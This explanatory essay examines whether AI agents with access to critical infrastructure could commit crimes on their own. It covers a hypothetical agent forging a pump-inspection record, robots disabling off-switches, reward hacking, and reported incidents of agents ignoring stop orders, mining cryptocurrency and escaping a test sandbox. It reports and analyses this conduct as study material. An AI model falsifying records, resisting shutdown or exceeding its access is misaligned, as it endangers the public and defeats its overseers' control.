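# Could an AI with access to critical infrastructure turn criminal, and how does the risk compare with human crime?

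## What it would mean for an AI system to turn criminal

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task, taking many actions in a row instead of only answering questions. It can run code, send messages, place orders or change the settings of another computer system. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review written to inform governments, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that agents work "with little to no human oversight". Agents are useful mostly because of this independence, but it also raises the question of whether one could commit a serious crime that nobody ordered, and how that danger compares with the danger from human criminals, saboteurs and corrupt employees.

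### One failed pump, three explanations

Suppose a water utility uses an AI agent to schedule maintenance. The agent reads the sensor logs, decides which pump needs attention and when, books the crews and closes the work orders. Some jobs require taking a pump out of service first, so the utility has also given the agent the same login that a control room operator would use. One week a dosing pump, which adds disinfectant to the water, fails after months without an inspection. The maintenance record shows an inspection that never took place. Several thousand people drink badly treated water.

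An employee with a grudge, or a stranger who had stolen that employee's login, may have told the agent to skip the pump and sign off the inspection anyway. This is misuse, meaning harm done by a person who uses an AI system as a tool.

The agent may also have closed the wrong work order by accident, because two pumps had almost identical labels in the database and the crew had inspected the other one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives a similar example in which an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.

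The remaining explanation is that the agent forged the record without being told to. A manager had told it to clear the backlog of overdue inspections by the end of the quarter, but no crew was free. The agent had access to the safety rule on dosing pumps, yet it filed a false inspection report because a filed report takes a pump off the overdue list. The manager never asked for a forgery and would have forbidden one. A rogue AI is an AI system that takes harmful actions like this, which no person instructed or wanted. The software doesn't have to "turn" for this to happen. The same agent had scheduled pumps properly all spring, and it forged the record when it no longer had an honest way to meet the target.

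Nobody ordered or wanted the label mix-up either, so a rogue act must differ from an accident in the information the agent had when it acted. Shah and colleagues mark this difference with the word "knowingly", which they use very broadly to include a bias that training has left in the model and harm that the model makes no attempt to hide. In *Rogue AI Moves Three Steps Closer*, the legal scholar Salib (2025) gives the example of a system trained to maximise a company's profit, which works out that theft or extortion is sometimes profitable. He argues that whether the system has "genuine" goals makes no difference to the people it robs, so long as it reliably behaves as if it had them. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that software doesn't know or choose anything, because verbs like "choose" need only describe how the system behaves.

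The forgery resulted from misalignment, a difference between the goals an AI system acts on and what its developers and users intended. The manager wanted the pumps inspected, but the agent was working towards an empty list. Misalignment is an ongoing condition of a system, though, whereas a rogue act is an event. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a system pursuing unintended objectives may still be under control if the safety measures around it are good enough. If the utility had required a crew leader to countersign every report, the same misaligned agent might have done no damage.

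Whether an AI system is aligned also depends on whose intentions count. Bengio and colleagues note that alignment can refer to the intentions of the developer, the user, a community or society as a whole, depending on context. An agent that follows a manager's instructions to falsify records is aligned with the manager but misaligned with nearly everyone else.

The three stories look alike from the outside because each leaves a dead pump and a false record. An investigator would need the instructions the agent received and the information it held at the time to tell them apart. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Shah and colleagues want to prevent misuse by keeping bad actors away from dangerous capabilities. They rely mostly on ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, to prevent accidents, which they expect to be much less likely to cause severe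 harm than misuse or misalignment. They propose to address misalignment with better training and oversight, plus a second line of defence designed to work even if the training fails.

Real cases will be less clear-cut than the pump. Shah and colleagues say that their areas overlap, and imagine a misaligned system that gets help from a malicious person. A more everyday mixture is prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a supplier's invoice. No authorised user asked for the harm, but a person did, so it belongs with misuse. The boss who says "I don't care how you do it" is harder to place. *Law-Following AI*, a law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that lack any built-in commitment to obeying the law, and so may be willing to break it for the people they serve. The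 forgery is closer to misuse if the boss would have welcomed it and a rogue act if the boss would have been appalled, but the agent's logs may not show which is true.

Published figures also don't use one agreed classification for these cases. Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Their "malfunctions" category includes both unreliability and AI systems escaping human control, so the label mix-up and the forgery both fall under it. Comparing counts of AI incidents from two publications therefore requires checking which scheme each uses.

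### Three senses of "criminal"

A human offender has done something the law forbids, usually with a guilty state of mind, and can usually stand trial for it. Software can do something the law forbids without having a guilty state of mind or being able to stand trial.

Judged by conduct alone, an AI agent that forges a safety record at a waterworks has done something people go to prison for. This judgment requires no theory of machine minds. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, calls this the "Fictive Approach", under which an AI agent has broken a law if a human who took the same action would have broken it. He compares it to the way people speak of a king who is immune from prosecution, whose acts can still be lawful or unlawful. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) likewise holds that agents acting in the world will in practice either comply with the law or violate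 it, whatever their legal status.

Legislators have also judged AI conduct by whether it would be a crime if a human did it. California's SB 53 does this in its definition of "catastrophic risk". Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and the explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* describes it. According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, the risk must be of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The listed causes include an AI model that acts without meaningful human oversight and either carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". The New York State Senate used the same words in its text for the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according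 to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both texts list a model's evasion of its developer's or user's control separately. That seems right, because an agent could escape its operators' control without robbing anyone, and the agent at the water utility forged its record while its operators could still switch it off.

The comparison with a human has limits, and O'Keefe would prefer the law to place real duties on AI agents. Agents may soon copy themselves and delegate work to the copies, deal with hundreds of people at once, or erase their own memory. A jury asked what crime a person would have committed by doing these things may have no basis for an answer. The water utility case already raises a smaller difficulty. Most crimes are defined partly by a state of mind, so the imagined person must have the same information as the agent. A clerk who mixed up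 two labels made a slip or was at worst careless, while one who had read the safety rule and signed anyway committed fraud. With that condition, the conduct test works well enough for cases like these.

The next sense concerns the state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*, a guilty mind. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, recognises four levels of it: a person may act purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, holds that an artificial entity has no mind in the law's sense and so can't have a guilty one. O'Keefe and colleagues think that an intention may consist largely of a plan, or a disposition to act towards some end, and that software could have one. The conduct test doesn't depend on whether intent applies to an AI, which is a separate dispute.

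"Criminal" can also describe conduct for which a court can convict someone. An AI agent is not a legal person, so for now only a human being or a company can be convicted, and it may not be the one a layman would expect. After a self-driving Uber test vehicle was involved in a death in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the human safety driver instead. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats the case as an example of liability falling on the nearest person, regardless of how much control that person had. At the water utility, the employee with a grudge would be easy to charge. If the agent forged the record unprompted, there may be nobody to convict, even if a person who did the same thing would have committed a crime.

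From here on, "criminal" refers to conduct that would be a crime if a person did it, unless a sentence states another meaning.

### Why access matters

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger lives or the economy, such as power, water, transport, hospitals and banking. Much of it runs on operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. A crash in a water utility's billing system, which is ordinary office computing, delays customers' bills, but a fault in the controller on a dosing pump can change the amount of chemicals in their water.

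The scheduling agent is on the office side, but its operator credentials also give it access to the operational technology, so it could stop a pump directly. In the story, it hurt people without doing so, by making a false entry in a maintenance database. Access to the records engineers rely on can be dangerous even when the agent can't operate any valves.

Before a hostile outsider can do any of this, they have to steal a password or find a flaw in the software, then get from the office network to the controllers, and learn enough about the plant to know which pump matters. Any of those steps can fail or set off an alarm. An insider, someone who uses authorised access to do harm, doesn't have to break in and usually already knows the plant.

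Terry Childs, the principal network engineer for San Francisco's telecommunications department, had legitimate administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network and denied others administrative control over parts of it. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) list him alongside better-known insiders such as Edward Snowden and the FBI official Robert Hanssen, who passed secrets to a foreign power. They argue that AI models with access now belong in the same category. They rely on official American definitions, which require authorised access and harm to national security but not malice, since the harm can be done "wittingly or unwittingly". By that standard, the agent at the water utility would be an insider in both the label mix-up and the forgery, so calling an AI system an "insider risk" does not by itself show that it would choose to do wrong.

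Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and at the AI Policy Network. They write more about defence and intelligence agencies than about waterworks. They report that AI models run on the US military's classified networks, and that the military's GenAI.mil platform has had more than 1.3 million users, some of whom build agents that handle sensitive unclassified data. Most of the rules against insider threats refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so they may not cover software.

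Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by human staff. This is a fair description of access, which determines how much damage an agent could do. An operator's login opens the same valves whoever holds it, and Shah and colleagues also treat a possibly misaligned AI system as an untrusted insider when they design defences. But the evidence Pistillo and colleagues offer doesn't establish that an AI would behave like human staff, or how often it would do damage. Much of that evidence comes from controlled tests built to provoke misconduct, and they concede that such tests don't necessarily predict what a model will do in deployment.

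### What people disagree about

There are three competing views of the danger. The first is that a capable enough AI could turn to criminal means without any human criminal directing it. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, is among the best-known people to have given warnings of this kind. The second blames the companies that build and release AI systems, and the third holds that human attackers, with or without AI tools, are the greater danger to infrastructure. Supporters of these views disagree about whether intent, punishment and deterrence apply to software at all, and about how readily AI systems do harm when they get the chance, both in controlled tests and on the real systems where agents caused incidents in 2026. They also disagree about whether an agent with access could do serious physical damage, and about how that risk compares with the crime people already commit.

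## The case that a capable AI could choose harmful means on its own

People who think an AI system could turn to crime unprompted start from an ordinary fact about planning. Achieving a goal usually requires getting other things first, and the quickest way to get them is sometimes illegal. They don't usually expect the AI to hate anybody. Elon Musk has presented versions of this argument to a far larger audience than the researchers who developed it, but the researchers' version, outlined below, is the easiest to examine.

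1. Training produces a system that pursues some goal.
2. The goal is not exactly the one its developers intended.
3. Access, money, computing power and freedom from interruption help with almost any goal.
4. Breaking the law is sometimes the most effective way to get these things, or to reach the goal directly.
5. A capable system finds the illegal route, and takes it unless something in its goal counts against doing so.

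### From chess to bank robbery

The oldest part of the case is the claim about useful resources. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His favourite example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. Omohundro (2013) explains in *Rational agents have universal drives* that the robot has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because an unplugged robot wins no games. More computing power would improve its play and money would pay for chess tutors, so it also has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would even kill a roboticist who kept trying to unplug it, because nothing in the goal of winning at chess counts against murder. The example is simplified, but it illustrates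 how an AI could commit crimes because of what its goal leaves out.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) extends this to a wide range of final goals. He argues that staying in operation, keeping its goals unchanged and acquiring resources would all make an agent more likely to succeed, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis, because an instrumental goal is one pursued to help achieve another. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent system could have the sole goal of counting grains of sand.

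Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they have a drive to file them. Similarly, an AI system would take money because it was useful for its goal. Even a modest goal doesn't guarantee modest behaviour. Bostrom imagines a system that only has to make 32 paperclips, but could go on acquiring resources forever to keep checking that it had made 32.

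An operator's simplest way to stop a crime in progress is to switch the agent off, so it matters a great deal whether the agent would allow it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, models the problem as a game in which a robot can either act at once, bypassing the human, or propose the action and give the human a chance to switch it off.

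Suppose, for illustration, that the robot estimates the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the human. Acting at once is then worth 1 on average. Asking first is worth 5, because a sensible human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, which is then worth 0. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone. But if the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, it can learn nothing from the human's decision. If the human presses the switch by mistake one time in ten, asking is worth only 9, and the robot gains by disabling the switch.

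So Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want machines to be uncertain about what people want and to treat an attempt to switch them off as information about it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result, that when humans reason imperfectly, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty isn't always enough. The 2016 paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to defer to its passenger. A robot has less reason to defer when the human's decisions are less reliable, which is a problem in a control room, where a tired operator may well press the wrong button.

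### Where a bad goal comes from

An AI might choose harmful means because its developers failed to specify exactly what they wanted. One way they fail is by using a measure that omits something important. Russell (2014) argues in *Of myths and moonshine* that if a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but the objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a power company scores an agent on its fuel bill, and the score doesn't include the temperature of the transmission lines. If overloading a line saves a little fuel, the agent will overload it, because ruining the line doesn't lower its score. Russell gives the example of a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone alive tumours so that it can run more drug trials.

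Reward hacking, a different failure, means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts much of the argument, but his *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects some good examples. Researchers rewarded one agent for seeing fewer tomatoes that needed watering, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on how high the top of the red brick was when the system released it. The system turned the red brick on end and let it fall.

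In the power company example, the fuel bill does go down and the harm is a side effect, but in the tomato example the tomatoes just stay dry. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, described the same problem in a chess robot that counts its victories in an internal register. If its goal is to make that number as big as possible, it can increase the number without playing chess. He suggested defining the goal by what should happen in the world. That is good advice, but a developer can usually only reward what some instrument or record shows.

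This is how reward hacking could become a crime in infrastructure, as it did with the water utility's overdue list. Utilities keep much of what they know about their equipment in such records, so an AI that cheats on a measure can easily end up falsifying a record.

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a sensible reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys but also learned the goal of collecting keys. The extra goal did no harm until the agent reached a place with plenty of keys, where it collected them and ignored the chests.

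### Bengio's account of how an AI could go rogue

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, combined these points into a longer argument in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He calls a system "potentially rogue" if it could act in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity, which is far more serious harm than a forged inspection. He reasons that human brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle match them. A computer that learned as well as a person would then surpass people, because it could copy itself and share what the copies learned. Researchers already know how to train systems towards goals. If they built a superintelligent one whose goals didn't strictly include human well-being, it would be potentially rogue.

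Bengio grants that a system capable of harm might not do any. But he argues that nobody yet knows how to align such a system well enough, and that a slight misalignment gets worse as the system becomes more powerful than the people around it.

Bengio sees several ways this could happen. The simplest is that someone who wants to kill many people deliberately builds such a system, which counts as misuse in this report. A harmful subgoal might also emerge from an order that sounded acceptable. He imagines a military AI that is built to destroy an enemy's computer networks and comes to treat the enemy's people as obstacles. Or a system might discover that it can feed itself reward directly and then do whatever keeps the reward coming, a form of reward hacking called wireheading. Competition between companies and armies may also favour more autonomous designs, even if nobody wants a dangerous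 one.

His most useful comparison is with corporations. Society wants useful goods from them but gives them the cruder instruction to maximise profit while respecting the law. Some find loopholes or lobby to change the law. Others pollute and pay the fine because it is smaller than the profit, and criminal organisations are the extreme case. Salib, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, applies the same logic to software with his profit-maximising system, for which theft and extortion are worthwhile. He adds that such a system would have reason to resist correction, since it can't maximise profit once its owners have turned it off. The corporate cases show that a badly chosen target can lead to lawbreaking without anyone setting out to be a criminal. They are weaker evidence about AI, because people made every decision to pollute and pay the fine.

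### What a rule has to cost

If an AI treats breaking a rule as a penalty, like a fine, it could choose to break the rule when the gain exceeds the penalty. Suppose an agent has a lawful plan that succeeds with probability 0.70 and an unlawful plan that succeeds with probability 0.95, where success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0. Let λ (lambda) be the amount that breaking the rule subtracts from a plan's value, by the agent's own measure. The lawful plan is worth 0.70 and the unlawful one 0.95 − λ, so an agent that chooses the more valuable plan breaks the rule whenever λ is below 0.25.

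These numbers and those in the table are all invented. The table shows how the choice changes with λ and with the lawful plan's chance of success.

| Situation | λ | Value of lawful plan | Value of unlawful plan | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developers forgot the rule | 0 | 0.70 | 0.95 | Breaks it |
| Training instilled the rule weakly | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.85 | Breaks it |
| Training instilled the rule strongly | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.45 | Keeps it |
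| Strong rule, but the lawful plan is nearly hopeless | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.45 | Breaks it |

Omohundro's chess robot belongs in the top row, since nobody thought to penalize murder. A weakly trained rule is harder to notice, because the agent might recite it correctly and even follow it whenever the lawful plan is nearly as good. The rule can also have less effect if the agent isn't sure that it applies. If λ is 0.50 and the agent estimates a 40 per cent chance that a shortcut counts as falsification, the expected penalty is only 0.20, and the agent takes the shortcut.

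The bottom row shows the water utility's case. The scheduling agent could have had the same λ in the spring, when it acted honestly, as when it forged the record. Only the lawful plan's chance of success would have changed. An operator who watched the agent through the spring would have learned very little about how it behaves under pressure.

Another defence, besides raising λ, is to make forgery less likely to succeed. If a crew leader has to countersign each report, a forgery might succeed only 60 per cent of the time, and the lawful plan, at 0.70, is then the better choice even when λ is zero. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, makes a similar argument about AI systems that might start a conflict with humanity. Systems that are less likely to win also have less motive to fight, because cooperation looks better by comparison.

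Greater capability could make an agent more or less likely to choose a crime. One of Russell's slides, on machines that pursue a fixed and faulty objective, reads "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" In this example, a more capable agent would be better at finding the unlawful plan, and perhaps at getting round the countersignature. But it might also find a lawful plan that works 93 per cent of the time, which would leave it almost nothing to gain from a crime. The argument holds only if there are jobs where cheating still works much better than honest work as the agent improves. There probably are some, such as the inspection with no crew to do it, but this is an extra assumption.

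### Whether trained systems pursue goals at all

The arithmetic also assumes an agent that compares plans and takes the best one, which a lot of software doesn't do. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, criticizes the idea of a chess computer whose goal justifies any means. Ordinary chess programs support this criticism because they search only through legal chess moves, so they can't choose to rob a bank even if the money would help.

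An agent with a command line and an operator's login has many more options, but that shows only that it could pursue a goal by criminal means. *AI prediction case study 5* distinguishes Omohundro's claim that a generic AI design *could* end up with the drives he describes from his claim that it very likely *would*. It finds that the first claim is strongly supported and that the second needs more assumptions.

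Omohundro replies that competition makes systems more consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste money, and rivals can exploit the inconsistency. A system able to modify itself would remove such weaknesses and end up acting like the rational agent of economics textbooks. Bostrom, who agrees with him on most things, points out that an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it doesn't expect anyone to exploit them.

 

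Salib replies, more practically, that companies sell agents on the promise that a customer can assign a task, walk away and find it finished, so developers are trying to build systems that pursue goals reliably. A crime also requires much less than a takeover. The catastrophes Bostrom and Bengio describe seem to require a system that keeps one goal for a long time and in many different settings, while the scheduling agent only had to keep clearing its list until the end of the quarter.

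The experimental evidence on this is thin. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for agency, reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation as "weakly plausible". The rating means that the supporting evidence has serious limitations, not that the risk is improbable. They say their review doesn't refute the theoretical argument, which concerns systems more capable than those anyone had tested.

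### Whether human norms already supply the scruples

Thorstad's objection concerns the size of λ. He argues that money or power can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it, because an agent with several values doesn't sacrifice all the others to one. Money would help him with many of his own goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

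He thinks language models may already be like this. The tomato and key-collecting agents were simple systems, whereas a language model learns from text covering nearly everything people have written about, including right and wrong. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. Although the instruction was as badly specified as Russell's, the model supplied the moral limits it left out.

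That is a fair objection to the picture of AI as a genie who takes every wish literally, but it is a very easy test of λ. Nearly any model will condemn mass murder when asked about it directly, and an answer in conversation doesn't settle what an agent would do forty steps into a job with a deadline. Thorstad is also arguing against the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, which is a much larger claim than the one at issue here. He admits that he might bend his own scruples from time to time. Lapses like that would not lead an agent to take over, but they could lead it to falsify a pump inspection.

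Proponents reply that an AI might understand morality perfectly and still not be moved to follow it. Bostrom draws here on David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone to act. But the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and Bostrom acknowledges that it doesn't imply they are all equally easy to build. In 2012 he expected simple goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, to be easier to build into an AI than anything like human values. That looks less certain now that developers begin by training models on human writing.

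Salib replies that AI systems aren't good by default. Any good goals they have come from people, who instil them with laborious and imprecise techniques that often fail. Bostrom replies that a system might cooperate only because cooperation currently serves its goal, and its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn" once the situation changed. This could be true, but it's an uncomfortable argument to rely on, because it treats years of good conduct as very weak evidence and makes it hard to say what would count against it.

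In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may not help much with prediction, because without knowing an agent's goals one can't always tell which of its options would give it more power. The claim is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. A maintenance scheduler has no such chance, so to forecast its behaviour one would need to know its particular goals, its rules and the pressure it was under.

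### Krueger's claim that it has already happened

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, considers the debate settled. In *Rogue AI is already here*, a commentary published in *Fortune* in March, Krueger (2026) describes three incidents from the preceding three weeks. An AI agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told another agent not to act without her approval, but it deleted her emails in bulk despite her repeated orders to stop. A Chinese agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Krueger argues that three such incidents in three weeks are a pattern.

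Krueger writes that he expects more because developers "grow" these systems through something like trial and error instead of programming unbreakable rules into them, and because researchers don't understand how the resulting systems work. In the example above, this means no one can set λ to infinity or read off its value. He adds that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Krueger founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, and he wants a global halt to advanced AI development.

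The incidents support less than Krueger claims. Three cases are little evidence of how often this happens unless we also know how many agents were running during those weeks. They also don't all fit the argument. The agent in Yue's mailbox broke an explicit instruction, which is alarming, but nothing in Krueger's account shows that deleting her emails helped it achieve anything. It may have lost track of what she had told it. The cryptocurrency case looks most like the theory, since Omohundro's robot would seek computing power and money, but Krueger himself says "we have no idea why" it happened.

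Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, pointed to a stronger example that summer, when OpenAI's agents escaped a sealed test environment and broke into the company Hugging Face. He called it "GPT's first felony" in an interview for a *New York Times* article, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star republished as *When AI goes rogue* (2026). He thinks the agents took internet access because it was useful for the test they were trying to pass. They had a task, a resource that was off limits and a way to get it, so this case resembles the chess robot much more than a deleted inbox does.

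## Elon Musk's warnings and the reasons he gives

Musk has warned the public about AI since at least 2014. Most of his warnings concern the end of humanity or civilisation, and very few describe how an AI would cause it. The main exception is a story about an airliner that he told a meeting of American governors in 2017, which is also the part of his case most relevant to crime and infrastructure.

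### Demons, hedge funds and an airliner

In October 2014 Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that if he had to guess at "our biggest existential threat", it was probably AI. "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," he said, according to CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. He compared AI developers to the man in the stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. Bednar (2014) noted that Musk had already tweeted that AI could threaten humanity more than nuclear weapons. Neither remark contains an argument. In the demon comparison, Musk assumes that developers are overconfident, which he would have to show. He asked only for "some regulatory oversight".

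He came closer to an argument in Werner Herzog's documentary *Lo and Behold*. In a clip that Fortune (2016) published, Musk said the biggest risk was that an AI would "follow the will of people that establish its utility function", the formula it uses to score outcomes, rather than "develop a will of its own". He imagined a hedge fund that tells its AI only to maximise the value of a portfolio. The AI might bet against consumer companies, buy shares in arms makers and start a war. On this account, an AI could be dangerous without rebelling if it obeyed a badly written goal.

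In July 2017, he first explained how trading software would start a war, in a talk to the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island. In the transcript from The Singju Post, he recalls the Malaysian airliner shot down near the border between Ukraine and Russia, which raised tensions between Russia and the European Union. He said an AI with the portfolio goal could "hack into the Malaysian Airlines aircraft routing server", send a plane over a war zone and then send an anonymous tip that an enemy aircraft was overhead. He called this "purely a hypothetical", and GeekWire also quoted him as saying he didn't think it had actually occurred.

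The goal in this story is ordinary, since every fund manager tries to make a portfolio worth more. As with Omohundro's chess robot, nothing in the instruction counts against murder. By the conduct test, the means amount to hacking and mass murder. But a prosecutor would struggle to convict anyone of the murders, because the fund's owners asked only for good returns and the soldiers who fired would have believed they were shooting at a military aircraft.

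The AI in the story changes data that an airline relies on, then lies to people who have missiles. It has no weapon of its own and never touches the plane's controls. This indirect method seems to be the most realistic part of Musk's example, and it resembles the false inspection record at the water utility.

The rest of the plan is much less likely to work. The AI has to get into the routing system, the pilots and air traffic controllers have to accept the new route, someone on the ground has to believe the tip and fire in time, and the portfolio has to gain from what follows. To illustrate with an invented figure, if each step had a 50 per cent chance of success, the whole plan would work about 6 per cent of the time. By Musk's account, the real disaster amplified tensions but didn't lead to a war between Russia and the European Union. The fund might not need a war, though, if a scare was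 enough to raise the price of arms shares. Long odds also deter a human criminal, who risks prison, more than they would deter software that loses nothing by failing.

Musk never estimated how likely any of this was. He thought people wouldn't react until they saw robots killing people in the street, so he told the story to make harm from software vivid to them. It is a good example of how an AI could commit a crime in pursuit of an ordinary goal, but it isn't evidence that an AI would do so.

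### From regulators to a pause

Musk's better-developed argument to the governors was that competition makes companies race to build AI. Rivals will crush any company that holds back, and shareholders will complain if it slows down, so only a regulator can slow all of them at once. He compared this to aviation, where even people who dislike regulation want someone to check that manufacturers aren't cutting corners. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, asked what rules he had in mind beyond "slow down". Musk answered that a new agency should first find out what the companies were doing and then write rules. His answer was vague, but that order was sensible if, as he claimed, the government had no insight into the technology.

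In September 2017, after Vladimir Putin said that the leader in AI would rule the world, Musk posted that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. He added that one of the AIs might start the war "if it decides that a preemptive strike is most probable path to victory" (Gajanan, 2017, *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause*). This resembles the portfolio story, except that the AI's goal is victory rather than profit. But Musk also blamed people, claiming that governments would take AI from companies "at gunpoint, if necessary" (TurnTo23, *Elon Musk predicts World War III*).

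In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He later launched his own AI company, xAI, according to *Elon Musk, interviu* on the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare. That September he attended a closed Senate forum, where he called AI a double-edged sword. *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023) cites a person in the room who said Musk wanted senators to worry about "deeper AI" in enormous data centres, not self-driving cars. Musk may have been sincere, but he sells cars and so had a commercial interest in giving this advice.

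### The 10 to 20 per cent estimate

At an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2024, Musk said AI was "most likely going to be great", but there was a chance, "that could be 10% to 20%, that it goes bad". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*, reports no calculation behind the figure, no time period for it and no definition of "bad".

Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked Musk about his estimate in July 2026 and reminded him that he had since applied the same figure to killer robots wiping out humanity. He replied that the risk is "not zero", according to the transcript of The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). When she asked about the number again, he talked about the eventual heat death of the universe. CursDeGuvernare reported that he had stood by his estimate, but in this exchange he neither repeated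 nor withdrew it.

The estimate is best treated as a hunch, and it concerns extinction rather than an AI poisoning a town's water or blacking out a city. A person could put the chance of extinction at 15 per cent and think AI sabotage will stay rare until then, or rule out extinction and still expect an AI to forge an inspection every week.

### Enjoying the ride

In April 2026 Musk testified in Oakland in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had co-founded, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He told the court that AI "could kill us all" and urged a future more like *Star Trek* than *Terminator*. The Miami Herald column *Elon Musk's 4 court words just changed the AI debate* argued that the warning carries more weight because he gave it under penalty of perjury. But the oath bears only on whether Musk believes what he says, since he has no special knowledge of the future.

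By July Musk sounded calmer. He told The Economist that he had decided to "look on the bright side" and that he couldn't stop AI if he wanted to. He said people probably shouldn't press a stop button even if one existed, because the most likely outcome was abundance for all. He gave the interview on a Monday, before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. That Wednesday he posted "We are in the Singularity", a term for the point when AI drives change too fast for people to predict or control.

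Musk still wanted precautions. He proposed that the leading companies, including Chinese ones, hold a call every week or two and give each other a week or two to test new models before release. Rivals would use the model remotely, without getting a copy. If they found a danger that its developer refused to fix, they would alert the American or Chinese government. Musk argued that competitors can judge a new model and "keep each other honest", whereas officials without deep technical knowledge can't judge one. As evidence, he said that Amazon, rather than anyone in government, had noticed the cybersecurity risks of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

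This is a large change from 2017, when he wanted regulators because competing companies couldn't restrain themselves. Rivals have a reason to find faults in each other's models, but they also have a reason to exaggerate those faults, or to go easy on everyone so that their own release isn't delayed. A review just before release would also come too late to prevent a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during an internal evaluation. And a week of testing would reveal little about an agent like the one at the water utility, which behaved well all spring. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, adds that several leading companies already share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, and that xAI is not a member.

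On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Musk's whole response, as quoted in The American Conservative's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*, was "Dario is right." Altman also agreed, and promised to admit independent evaluators to OpenAI. Musk's response is consistent with his July view, since slowing AI is different from stopping it, but he promised nothing. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, called the response "three words that cost Elon Musk nothing" and noted that neither man had defended the idea after President Trump rejected it.

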